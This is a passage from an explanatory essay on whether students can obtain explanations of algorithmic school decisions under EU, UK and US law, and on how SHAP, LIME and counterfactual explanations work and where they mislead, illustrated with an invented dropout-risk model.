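An essay grader clearly belongs on this list. A dropout score is harder to classify because the list does not mention it. It might count if the school uses it to place students in courses, but this is less clear if the school uses it only to offer tutoring. AI-text detectors are also hard to classify, because the last entry covers behaviour "during tests" and students write most essays at home. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people. Gothenburg's software would probably have fallen outside the Act, because people wrote its rules by hand and the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. The GDPR is not limited to systems that make such inferences.

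The Act divides its duties between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, here the school that uses it. The provider must design the system so that the school can interpret its output and use it properly. Its instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, any functions that help to explain an output. The provider must also make human oversight possible, so that staff can understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance on it, and override it. The school must assign this oversight to competent, trained people and tell students that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Under these duties, the school receives most of the technical information, and students learn little beyond the fact that the system is used.

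*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives students their own right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the student considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

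Unlike Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the right in Article 86 does not require that a machine decided alone, so a student could use it even if a teacher made the final decision after seeing a score. It also concerns the decision more than the model. A school could describe what part the score played and the main grounds for its decision without knowing how the vendor's model works. A student might argue that the reasons for the score are a main element of the decision, but the text is unclear on this. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills gaps that the GDPR leaves.

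### Can anyone use Article 86 yet?

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and Euronews (2025) listed the evaluation of school exams among the affected uses. The proposal led to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which moved the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Its stated reasons include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

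The delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules on classifying systems as high-risk and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter, and the new regulation did not amend it. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so the right appears to have applied since then.

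Article 86 covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6(2), the rule that makes those systems high-risk, does not apply until December 2027. A school could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. A student could reply that Annex III already exists, that Article 86 refers to it directly, and that lawmakers could have explicitly postponed the right to an explanation if they had wanted to.

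A transitional rule in the European Union's amended text supports the school's argument. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the new date in December 2027, the Act applies to its operators only if someone significantly changes the design afterwards. Deployers are operators, and Article 86 is part of the Act. Read literally, the rule would leave every system that schools use today outside Article 86 until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which would include many state schools, have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an old system, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains, so a private university might buy an unchanged product in 2029 and still avoid the duties.

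The case for reading Article 86 literally is strong, but whether the article can be used now is unsettled. The Commission has also not finished its guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It published a draft in May 2026 and must publish the final version by August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For now, a student in the EU has a stronger claim to an explanation under the GDPR.

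### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rule on automated decisions. Since February 2026, institutions no longer need to fit one of the three exceptions before they let a machine decide, unless they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which is still subject to tighter limits. But they must tell people about significant decisions made this way, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request.

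The 2025 act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". In judging whether involvement was meaningful, institutions must consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. This makes it harder to count a clerk merely confirming scores as meaningful involvement, though much will depend on how the regulator and the courts interpret "meaningful".

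UK law still includes the right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling does not bind British courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account. A British university that follows the ruling is probably safe, but sending only a formula is risky.

### The United States

No federal law gives American students a general right to have an automated decision explained. Constitutional due process applies to public institutions and protects people against losing something they already have, such as the Houston teachers' jobs. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a student the accusation before even a short suspension. If the student denies it, the school must explain its evidence and hear the student's side. Courts require less in disputes about academic performance.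 Due process usually doesn't protect applicants, because they don't yet have a place to lose. Private universities such as Adelphi are bound mainly by their own rules and state law.

The main federal law on student records, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA), covers institutions that receive federal education funding. Parents can inspect a child's records within 45 days of asking, and can request corrections and a hearing. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on entering higher education. FERPA's regulations also require schools to answer reasonable requests for "explanations and interpretations" of the records. This rule probably covers a risk score in a student's file, but it dates from a time when explaining a record meant explaining an abbreviation or a test result, and it sets no standard for explaining a model. The Supreme Court decided in 2002 that people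 cannot sue under FERPA, and the law gives no rights to applicants who never attend the institution.

California's new rules on automated decisions are closer to the European model but apply to few schools. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that they take effect on 1 January 2027 and apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. These are mostly large for-profit companies, so the rules do not cover public and non-profit universities. If a covered for-profit college uses software to replace human judgement in admissions, an applicant can ask how the software used her data to produce its output and what part that output played in the decision.

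Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but it never took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions about access to education if software "materially influences" them, so an institution can't avoid it just by having a person sign off. It excludes classroom personalisation and routine student support that has no such influence. The law therefore probably wouldn't cover an early-warning system that only prompts an offer of tutoring, but it might cover one that keeps students out of an advanced course.

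After an adverse decision, the institution has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. It must also say how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data the system used. The person affected can ask the institution to correct wrong data and to have a trained human reconsider the decision, but only as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

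None of this includes the reasons for a score. The 2024 law would have required institutions to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The new law requires that the human reviewer have access to the principal factors behind the output, but it does not require the institution to share them with the student. The right to correction also excludes predictions and scores. An institution can withhold trade secrets if it tells the person it is doing so, whereas in the EU it must submit them to a court or regulator.

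Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and institutions generally get 60 days to correct a violation first. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC criticises the lack of a right to sue. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's promise to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding, and asks for at least twelve months to prepare. The detailed rules were still in interim draft in October 2026.

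### One refused applicant

Suppose a university rejects an applicant in January 2027. Its model scored her 64, and the university rejects everyone below 70 without anyone reading the file. She would have scored 71 if her mathematics grade had been one step higher.

| Place | What she could obtain | What would satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Her data and score, and an explanation of how the model used the data; human review if the university relies on a contract or consent | A plain account of which data counted and how, which could include the sentence about mathematics; the formula alone would fail |
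| UK | Her data and score, information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | Probably the same account as in the EU |
| US, public university in most states | Usually nothing under due process or FERPA | No explanation required |
| California, for-profit college that the rules cover | The logic of the software, its output and how the college used it | An account of how the software turned her data into the score |
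| Colorado | A description of the decision and the software's role, details of the system, correction of wrong data and possibly human review | A statement that a scoring system led to the refusal; no reasons for the 64 |

In the EU she could also argue that the university had no right to leave the decision to a machine, unless it could show that one of the three exceptions applied. Her position in Colorado is less certain than the table suggests, because the Colorado General Assembly lets institutions subject to FERPA rely on their existing procedures for student records, which are for students, and she never became a student.

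None of these rules requires the university to interpret a neural network's internal computation. A post-hoc explanation can satisfy the European and Californian rules if it is accurate and clear, and Colorado does not require even that. A feature attribution might help in Europe, but only if the university explained in plain words what its numbers meant.

Now suppose an admissions officer reads every file and treats the score as one factor among several. In the EU, the applicant could still get a copy of her data, including the score, but she would lose the guaranteed explanation under Article 15(1)(h). If Article 86 applied, it would fill that gap, and the university could satisfy it by saying, for example, that the score counted for half of the decision and that her mathematics grade and a weak reference were the main reasons for refusing her. The British safeguards and the Californian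 rules would no longer apply. Colorado's rules would still apply, because a score that counts for half of the decision materially influences it.

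## How is an explanation computed after the decision?

The post-hoc methods SHAP, LIME and counterfactual explanation all change parts of a student's record, run the model again and compare the outputs. They differ in which altered records they use and how they turn the comparison into an explanation.

The steps are easiest to follow on a model small enough to write out in full. Suppose an early-warning system uses three yes/no features: frequent absence (A), a failed course (C) and a change of school (M, for "move"). That allows eight kinds of student, and the model gives them these invented risks of dropping out:

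| Features present | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| M | 0.20 |
| C | 0.35 |
| C and M | 0.35 |
| A | 0.40 |
| A and M | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.70 |
| A, C and M | 0.80 |

The school flags every student with a risk of 0.50 or more. Lena, an invented student, has all three features and a risk of 0.80. She asks why the school flagged her.

Her question has no simple answer because the features interact. Frequent absence raises the risk by 0.20 for a student with no other problem, by 0.35 for one who has failed a course, and by 0.45 for one who has also changed school. Reporting a single number for absence requires a rule for combining these amounts.

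### SHAP

The rule behind SHAP comes from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a formula for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied it to features.

The calculation starts from a reference student, here one with none of the three features and a risk of 0.20. The software gives this student Lena's features one at a time, which brings the risk to 0.80, and records how much each feature adds. Because the features interact, these amounts depend on the order, so the software repeats the process for every order and averages the amounts for each feature.

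| Order of adding | A adds | C adds | M adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, M | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A, M, C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C, A, M | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| C, M, A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| M, A, C | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| M, C, A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.317 | 0.242 | 0.042 |

Apart from rounding, the three averages add up to 0.60, the whole difference between Lena and the reference student. Shapley's formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

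share of feature i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have Lena's values and all others have the reference student's. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For frequent absence, the sum is (1/3 × 0.20) + (1/6 × 0.35) + (1/6 × 0.25) + (1/3 × 0.45), which is 0.317.

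Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only SHAP meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A feature missing from the input must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its number must not fall. The proof is a good reason to prefer SHAP to other ways of dividing up a score, but it applies only after someone has decided that the explanation should be a sum and has chosen what to compare the student with.

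The choice of comparison can change the explanation. Suppose the reference is a student who has failed a course but has neither of the other features, with a risk of 0.35. Lena's risk is 0.45 higher. Frequent absence accounts for 0.40 of that difference and the change of school for 0.05. The failed course gets nothing, because Lena and the reference student share it. Both sets of numbers are correct for the same model and the same student. In practice the software usually compares a student with the average over many others. *AI, Explainable AI and Evaluative AI*, a textbook chapter by López-Pernas, Oliveira and colleagues, gives the example of a student with a predicted grade of 55.22, where the average prediction is 68.35. The SHAP values divide the gap of about 13 points among features such as how often the student wrote in the course forum.

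The number of combinations doubles with every feature, so a model with 30 features has more than a billion. Software therefore estimates the shares from a sample or uses a shortcut for a particular form of model. Lundberg and Lee give a shortcut for a weighted sum of independent features, in which a feature's share is its weight times the difference between the student's value and the average value. The earlier formula was z = −3 + 0.15 × (days absent) + 0.8 × (courses failed). If the average student has three absences and one failed course, a student with ten absences and two failed courses gets 0.15 × 7 = 1.05 for the absences and 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 for the courses. These are shares of z, which the formula converts into a risk along a curve, so a school could not present them to a parent as percentage points of risk.

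### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP appeared. The method starts from the idea that a model may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave simply for students who closely resemble one another. LIME produces a simple formula that imitates the model for one student and others like them.

The software first makes altered copies of the student's record by switching off randomly chosen features. It runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and then fits a weighted sum to the outputs. In symbols, it looks for the simple formula g that minimises

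Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the model's output and π(z) is the weight, which falls exponentially with the squared distance from the original record. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. In their experiments Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the number of features that the explanation may mention. With a cap of two, Lena would not hear about her change of school.

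Lena's record has only eight possible copies, including the original, so the software can use them all. If all eight have equal weight, the best fit is

g = 0.1375 + 0.3125 × A + 0.2375 × C + 0.0375 × M

where each letter stands for 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. The coefficient for absence is the average risk of the four kinds of student with frequent absences, 0.5875, minus the average of the four without, 0.275. The results are close to the SHAP shares, but they do not add up to the model's output. For Lena the fitted formula gives 0.725 instead of 0.80.

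LIME is meant to concentrate on similar students, which equal weights don't do. Suppose instead that each difference from Lena divides a copy's weight by four. The coefficients rise to 0.392 for absence, 0.302 for the failed course and 0.072 for the change of school, because each feature counts for more when her other problems are present. The fit for Lena improves to 0.787, but for a student with none of the three features it gets much worse, giving 0.02 where the model gives 0.20. If the weights fall even faster with each difference, the coefficients approach 0.45, 0.35 and 0.10, the amounts by which Lena's risk would fall if only that feature were removed. The person who runs the software sets how fast the weights fall, and so partly determines how important absence appears.

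Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-style fit produces the SHAP shares if its weights follow a particular formula. With three features, the formula forces the fit to give exactly 0.20 for the reference student and 0.80 for Lena, and it weights the six combinations in between equally. The fit then gives 0.317, 0.242 and 0.042, the same shares as before.

LIME also works on text, by deleting words instead of switching off features. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation for one message listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. This fault didn't show in the accuracy figure, but it could be found without looking inside the model. A school could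 test an essay grader the same way, by deleting words from an essay and regrading it. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that if a model is strongly non-linear even among similar cases, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum fits and showing the result to the user.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives no shares and only states what would have had to differ. Many such statements are true of any student, so Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for one that changes the record as little as possible and keeps every other feature constant. For Lena, the task is to find the altered record x′ that

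minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < 0.50

where x is her real record, f is the model and d measures the distance between two records. To make this practical for a neural network, Wachter and colleagues minimise λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where y′ is the score they want. They increase λ step by step until the score comes close enough to y′.

If d counts the number of changed features, the search only has to try three single changes. Without the frequent absences, Lena's risk would be 0.35. Without the failed course, it would be 0.45. Without the change of school, it would be 0.70 and the flag would stay. Lena could therefore receive either of two correct explanations:

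- The school would not have flagged you if you had not been absent so often.
- The school would not have flagged you if you had passed the course.

One explanation points to Lena's attendance and the other to a retake. Both are correct because this model flags a student only if she has both frequent absences and a failed course, so changing either one clears the flag. Each explanation changes one feature, so distance can't be used to choose between them. The developer could give one change more weight, but that would mean judging which is harder for Lena, and the model contains no information about that. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, partly because a single one may depend on something the person cannot change.

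With more detailed features, the definition of distance matters even more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for the changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. When their distance measure counted one grade point as much as one exam point, the search produced absurd grade averages, such as 8.4 for a student who really had 2.7. When they instead divided each change by the feature's typical spread among students, the search left grade averages alone. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for both Black students it also changed their race to white.

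Those two answers showed that the network's predictions depended on race, which nobody could have seen by looking at its 941 weights. But a counterfactual that doesn't change race isn't evidence that race had no effect, because it describes only some of the features the score depends on.

People also tend to read more into a counterfactual than it contains. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a loan applicant who is told that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She is likely to assume that a larger balance would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money but is also older. With some models, neither is true. Günther and colleagues propose that the provider of an explanation should work out such limits and state them on a card in plain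 language. In Lena's case, the table of eight risks shows them. No student without frequent absences reaches 0.50, whatever her other features, and neither does any student without a failed course. The school could add that sentence to either explanation. Nobody can write out such a table for a model with dozens of features, so the provider has to calculate the limits.

### Advice that a student can follow

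"You would not have been flagged without the absences" describes the past, and Lena cannot undo an absence. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) distinguishes such explanations from consequential recommendations, which are about what the person should do now. Computer scientists call the search for these recommendations algorithmic recourse.

Whether an explanation can also serve as advice depends partly on how the developer defined the features. If "frequent absence" means more than ten days since September, perfect attendance from now on will not clear it before the next school year. If it means more than three days in the past month, Lena can clear it in a few weeks. A failed course disappears only if the school replaces the old grade after a retake. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for generating advice, therefore excludes historical records and characteristics such as age from the features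 it may change. It can also allow a feature to change in only one direction, since a person's level of education can rise but not fall.

Changing one thing often changes others. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a bank that lends to people whose income exceeds their spending by a certain amount. An applicant who is half a unit short would qualify by earning half a unit more if her spending stayed the same. If she spends half of any extra income, she needs to earn a full unit more, and if she spends all of it, no rise will help. Lena could have a similar problem if she had to miss other lessons to retake her course.

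Circumstances can also change between one decision and the next. Plečko and colleagues describe a student who fails an exam without having gone to the teaching assistants' office hours, and who can retake it two weeks later. A counterfactual about the first exam keeps everything else about that day the same. By the retake, her ability will be much the same, but her sleep and stress may differ. So even if going to office hours would have got her through the first exam, it may not get her through the second.

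Two works from 2026 try to produce feasible advice for students. The first, *KTCF* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026), explains knowledge tracing models, which predict from a student's past answers whether she will get the next question right. It looks for earlier answers that would have had to be different for the model to predict success. It can only change wrong answers to right ones, and it favours few changes and skills close to the one the next question tests. Kim, Lee and Kim tested the method on 200 answer histories from a large set of mathematics exercises, choosing students who had got more than 45% of their answers wrong. In two older methods, 50% and 62% of the suggested changes would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. Such changes are useless as advice, and *KTCF* rules them out by design.

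It also found a valid counterfactual for 93% of the histories, against 73% and 88% for the older methods. But the older methods started their search from random answers, and when Kim and colleagues started theirs the same way, their figure fell to 72%. The counterfactuals are also long, changing on average about 50 of some 200 past answers. Software then converts them into an ordered list of skills to practise, and in the published example, on recognising leap years, the list is short and sensible. But practice adds new answers to a student's history and leaves the old mistakes in place, so the model's output may not change as it does in the counterfactual. Kim and colleagues have not yet tested the advice on students.

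Le, Abel and Laforge (2026), in *From Student Risk Prediction to SC2R*, avoid this problem by searching over future actions instead of past records. They used a logistic regression to predict whether a student will pass an assignment, based on online course data taken 14 and 7 days before it was due. The possible actions include reviewing quizzes, rereading course pages and attending a support session, and each is assigned a value for the effort it takes. The software searches for the plan that takes the least effort while raising the predicted chance of passing above a target. The plan must fit into the time left, stay within a limit on total effort and leave the student's fixed characteristics unchanged. An optional check tests whether the activities will be available on the planned days.

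All 127,972 plans the software produced reached the target and met the basic constraints. The average plan contained just over one action and raised the predicted chance of passing by 38 percentage points. In a separate test on 200 cases, Le and colleagues switched on the availability check, and one plan in eight failed it. Those plans passed every other test, but a student could not have carried them out. Many plans also stopped being reliable after the researchers retrained the model on the data.

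A gain of 38 points from about one action is suspiciously large. The model measures activity in clicks, and students who click more probably differ in many other ways from those who click less. Le and colleagues say their study does not show that following a plan would improve results.

### What the numbers assert

Without the failed course, the model would give Lena 0.45 instead of 0.80, and the school would not flag her. Her counsellor would get a different result by subtracting the course's SHAP share, 0.242, from 0.80. That gives 0.558, which is still high enough for a flag. The subtraction fails because the share is an average over six orders, and in four of them the software adds the failed course to a student who lacks at least one of Lena's other features. As Günther and colleagues explain, a SHAP share is guaranteed to match the effect of changing a feature only if the model is additive,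 meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each feature. The 0.242 is the part of the gap between Lena's score and that of one particular reference student that Shapley's rule assigns to the failed course.

A LIME coefficient describes the fitted formula, and it describes the model only as well as that formula fits. Both methods explain the score and take no account of the threshold. They give the change of school a small positive number, although it never decides whether this model flags anyone. A counterfactual is about the flag, and anyone who can run the model can check it with a single run. But it covers one altered record, and it does not rank the features or rule out other ways to clear the flag. How much any of these outputs reveals about the model's treatment of other students depends on how simple the model is, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are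 Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

None of the three outputs is a claim that changing a feature would change Lena's real chance of dropping out, though it is easy to read them that way. López-Pernas and colleagues give the example of a counterfactual in which 20% more forum participation and more regular viewing of lectures turn a predicted fail into a pass. They suggest that a language model could reword it for students as "To improve your chances of passing, consider increasing your forum participation", which changes a statement about the prediction into one about the student's chances. SHAP's own documentation includes an article that warns against this step, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues. The difference can matter in practice. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout*,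 which studied engineering students, found that the variables most strongly associated with dropout were not the ones whose change would reduce it most efficiently.

Advice that only changes the prediction can do harm. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes reversing a model's decision from improving the situation the model is supposed to predict, and calls advice that achieves only the first a recommendation to fool the predictor. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and Jabbari, 2026) adds that if many people follow such advice, the model becomes less accurate, and the advice may stop working once the model's owner retrains it. A teacher could clear Lena's flag by no longer recording her absences. The model would then give her a risk of 0.35, as the counterfactual stated, but she would be as likely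 to drop out as before.

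## When does a post-hoc explanation mislead?

A school can calculate an explanation correctly and still leave a student with a false idea of how its model works. Lena, the invented student from the previous section, has a risk of 0.80. Compared with a reference student whose risk is 0.20, her SHAP shares are 0.317 for frequent absence (A), 0.242 for a failed course (C) and 0.042 for a change of school (M). Apart from rounding, a quite different model would have given her the same figures:

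risk = 0.20 + 0.317 × A + 0.242 × C + 0.042 × M

The letters are 1 or 0 as before. This model is additive, so each SHAP share is the amount that the feature adds for every student. The two models agree only about Lena and the reference student.

| Features present | Original model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| M | 0.20 | 0.242 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.442 |
| C and M | 0.35 | 0.483 |
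| A | 0.40 | 0.517 |
| A and M | 0.45 | 0.558 |
| A and C | 0.70 | 0.758 |
| A, C and M | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The original model flags only students with both frequent absences and a failed course, whereas the additive model flags every student with frequent absences and no one else. Without the failed course, Lena's score would be 0.45 in the original model, which would remove her flag, but 0.558 in the additive model, which would keep it. She cannot tell from her explanation which model the school uses, or therefore whether retaking the course would remove the flag. The counsellor who subtracted 0.242 from 0.80 was in effect assuming the additive model.

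Many other models also fit the explanation. The original model consists of eight risks, and Lena has four independent facts about them: her own risk, the reference student's risk and two of the shares. The third share adds no information, because the three must sum to the gap between the two students' risks. The explanation does rule out some models, such as any in which absence has no effect on anyone's score, because the share for absence would then have been zero.

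But a share of zero does not prove that a feature has no effect. Suppose the school compares Lena with a student who is also often absent but has neither of the other features. That student's risk is 0.40. Adding the failed course first raises the risk by 0.30, and adding it after the change of school raises it by 0.35, so its share is 0.325. The change of school gets the average of 0.10 and 0.05, which is 0.075. Absence gets 0, because both students have it.

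The school could defend comparing Lena with other often-absent students, perhaps because its counsellors deal with them as a group. But the school would not have flagged her without the absences on her record. If a clerk had recorded them wrongly, her parents would see a zero next to "absence" and have no reason to check the register.

### How much an explanation rules out

In work revised in November 2026, Günther and colleagues ask what a person can rule out about a model after receiving an explanation of one output. Suppose Lena knows only that the school uses a decision tree. Before the explanation, the candidates are all the trees that give her a risk of 0.80. Afterwards, they are the trees that give her both that risk and the same SHAP shares. Now draw a random sample of other students and list every combination of scores that the candidates could give them. The explanation is informative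 if, for large enough samples, there is some chance that it has shortened the list. In symbols:

P( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

S is the sample, F_predict is the set of candidates before the explanation and F_explain is the set afterwards. The symbol ⊊ means that the left side is only a part of the right side. This test is easy to pass, because an explanation only has to exclude one way of scoring students almost identical to Lena.

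SHAP fails this test if the tree can have any depth and the features are continuous, such as time spent online. To calculate Lena's shares, the software mixes her values with other people's, so the shares depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for records that have at least one value in common with hers. Another student will almost never have spent exactly the same time online. A deep enough tree can therefore isolate each sampled student's record in a region too small to include any record that shares a value with Lena's, and assign any score there. An adjustment elsewhere keeps the average the same. Lena's explanation is then identical however the tree scores the other students.

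The result also holds for a sum of trees of unlimited size, one for each feature. In such a model, SHAP gives each feature's exact contribution relative to the average. But Lena would learn only what her 412 minutes online contributed, and the contribution at 413 minutes could be anything.

Günther and colleagues prove the same about gradients for differentiable functions, which are smooth enough to have a slope everywhere. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes by a tiny amount, and LIME computes a variant of it. Without further limits, a function can have any slope at Lena's record and curve away from that slope right beside it. Counterfactuals fail similarly because each one shows the decision for only one other record. The exception is a counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one, since every record closer to Lena's must then get the same decision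 as hers. Practical software usually searches by rules of thumb, so it cannot guarantee this.

Explanations become informative again if the reader knows that the model is simple. A tree that asks at most K questions in a row has at most 2^K endpoints, and therefore at most 2^K different scores. A large enough sample can use up all the endpoints, leaving none spare to keep Lena's shares unchanged. For gradients, limiting how steep the slope can be and how quickly it can change is enough.

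A limit on how fast the score changes also makes counterfactuals more useful, if the school reports the counterfactual's score. Suppose the school guarantees that one hour of absence never changes the risk by more than 0.01, and tells Lena that her risk would have been 0.45 with 20 hours of absence instead of 40. She can then work out that 24 hours would also have kept her below 0.50. She could not do this without knowing the limit, so using a simple model helps students only if the school also tells them the limit.

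These negative results do not apply to Lena's case. With three yes/no features, a large enough sample includes every kind of student. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative about functions on a fixed grid if every combination of values can occur. Lena's explanation is therefore informative in their sense, but she still could not learn from it whether to retake the course.

The theorems cover tables of features, not text, so they don't apply directly to an essay grader. They hold for any finite number of explanations, so even a parents' group that pooled a thousand SHAP explanations of an unrestricted tree could not rule out with certainty any pattern of scores for other students. Günther and colleagues leave open whether the group could still reach probable conclusions.

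They also prove only what an unrestricted model could do, so they don't show how erratic the models in schools are. If a model varies smoothly, the natural reading of an explanation may be roughly right, but the student has no guarantee of it. Erratic explanations do occur. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* gives an example in which people of almost the same age got SHAP values for age with opposite signs.

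### Disagreement between methods

In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) compared five explanation methods using student records from five online courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The courses covered subjects from signal processing to African cities. The researchers left out students whose first two weeks made failure almost certain, which cut the number from 75,992 to 19,805. For each course, they trained a neural network to predict whether a student would pass from 42 weekly measures of activity, such as videos watched and time spent on quizzes.

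They then explained the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. They used LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two counterfactual methods, DiCE and CEM. DiCE searches for small changes that would reverse a prediction, and CEM searches for what must stay absent for the prediction to stand. The sample was small because the counterfactual methods took about half an hour per student.

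In one signal-processing course, each of the five methods listed its top five features, and together the lists contained 13 different features. The total could have ranged from five, if the methods fully agreed, to 25, if their lists had no overlap. LIME gave weight to only a few features, all from the second half of the course. A tutor who relied on LIME would have looked mainly at how students watched videos from week 5 onwards, while one who relied on CEM would also have looked at quizzes and at the first week.

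Across all the courses, the explanations clustered by method, so the features that seemed important depended more on the choice of explanation software than on whether students were learning about microcontrollers or African cities. The two versions of SHAP agreed closely, as they should, because they estimate the same quantity. DiCE's results were fairly close to theirs, and LIME's were the furthest from the others.

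Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. Lena's change of school has a positive SHAP share but appears in neither of her counterfactuals, and both results are correct. LIME will also differ from the other methods in any such comparison because it lists only a few features. Swamy and colleagues converted all the results into positive scores between 0 and 1, so their figures do not show whether the methods agreed on which features help or harm students.

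Researchers tested explanations from LIME, SHAP and CEM against a map of prerequisites from the instructor of a signal-processing course. Week 5 builds on week 4, and all three methods gave some weight to week 4 when the network predicted results on the week 5 assignment. Week 9 builds on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME showed no sign of this, and SHAP and CEM showed only faint signs. However, the network received measures of activity, not performance, so it may have made little use of the earlier weeks, in which case LIME was right. Because the researchers did not know what the network relied on, the test could not show which method to believe.

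Newer work in education adds little independent confirmation. The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) includes the same study as a chapter. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) applies SHAP to student data from ASSISTments, an online learning platform. It reports that its repeated runs shared many of the same students, which made the results look more certain than they were. This problem can affect any test of stability.

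Outside education, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found a similar pattern in German credit records. Different versions of SHAP ranked the same ten features as most important, but only six of them were in LIME's top ten. Explanation software can also give unstable results when the model stays the same, and Günther and colleagues cite *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) on this problem.

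### Explanations from an opponent

The choice of explanation method matters more when the person choosing has something to gain. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative situations, where everyone wants the system to work well, from adversarial ones, where the provider and the recipient of an explanation have opposed interests. A developer looking for faults is in a cooperative situation, while a rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision is in an adversarial one. The paper's adversarial examples include university admissions. A counsellor who uses a dropout score to offer a student tutoring wants what the student wants, but the school's interests may conflict with the student's if it uses the same score to keep her out of an advanced course.

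The provider does not have to lie, because it can choose the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. Bordt and colleagues show how much these choices matter:

- In German credit records with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of those they generated for a typical person with one model also worked for another model that had reached the same decision.
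- Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed.
- On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels, which could not have learned anything useful.

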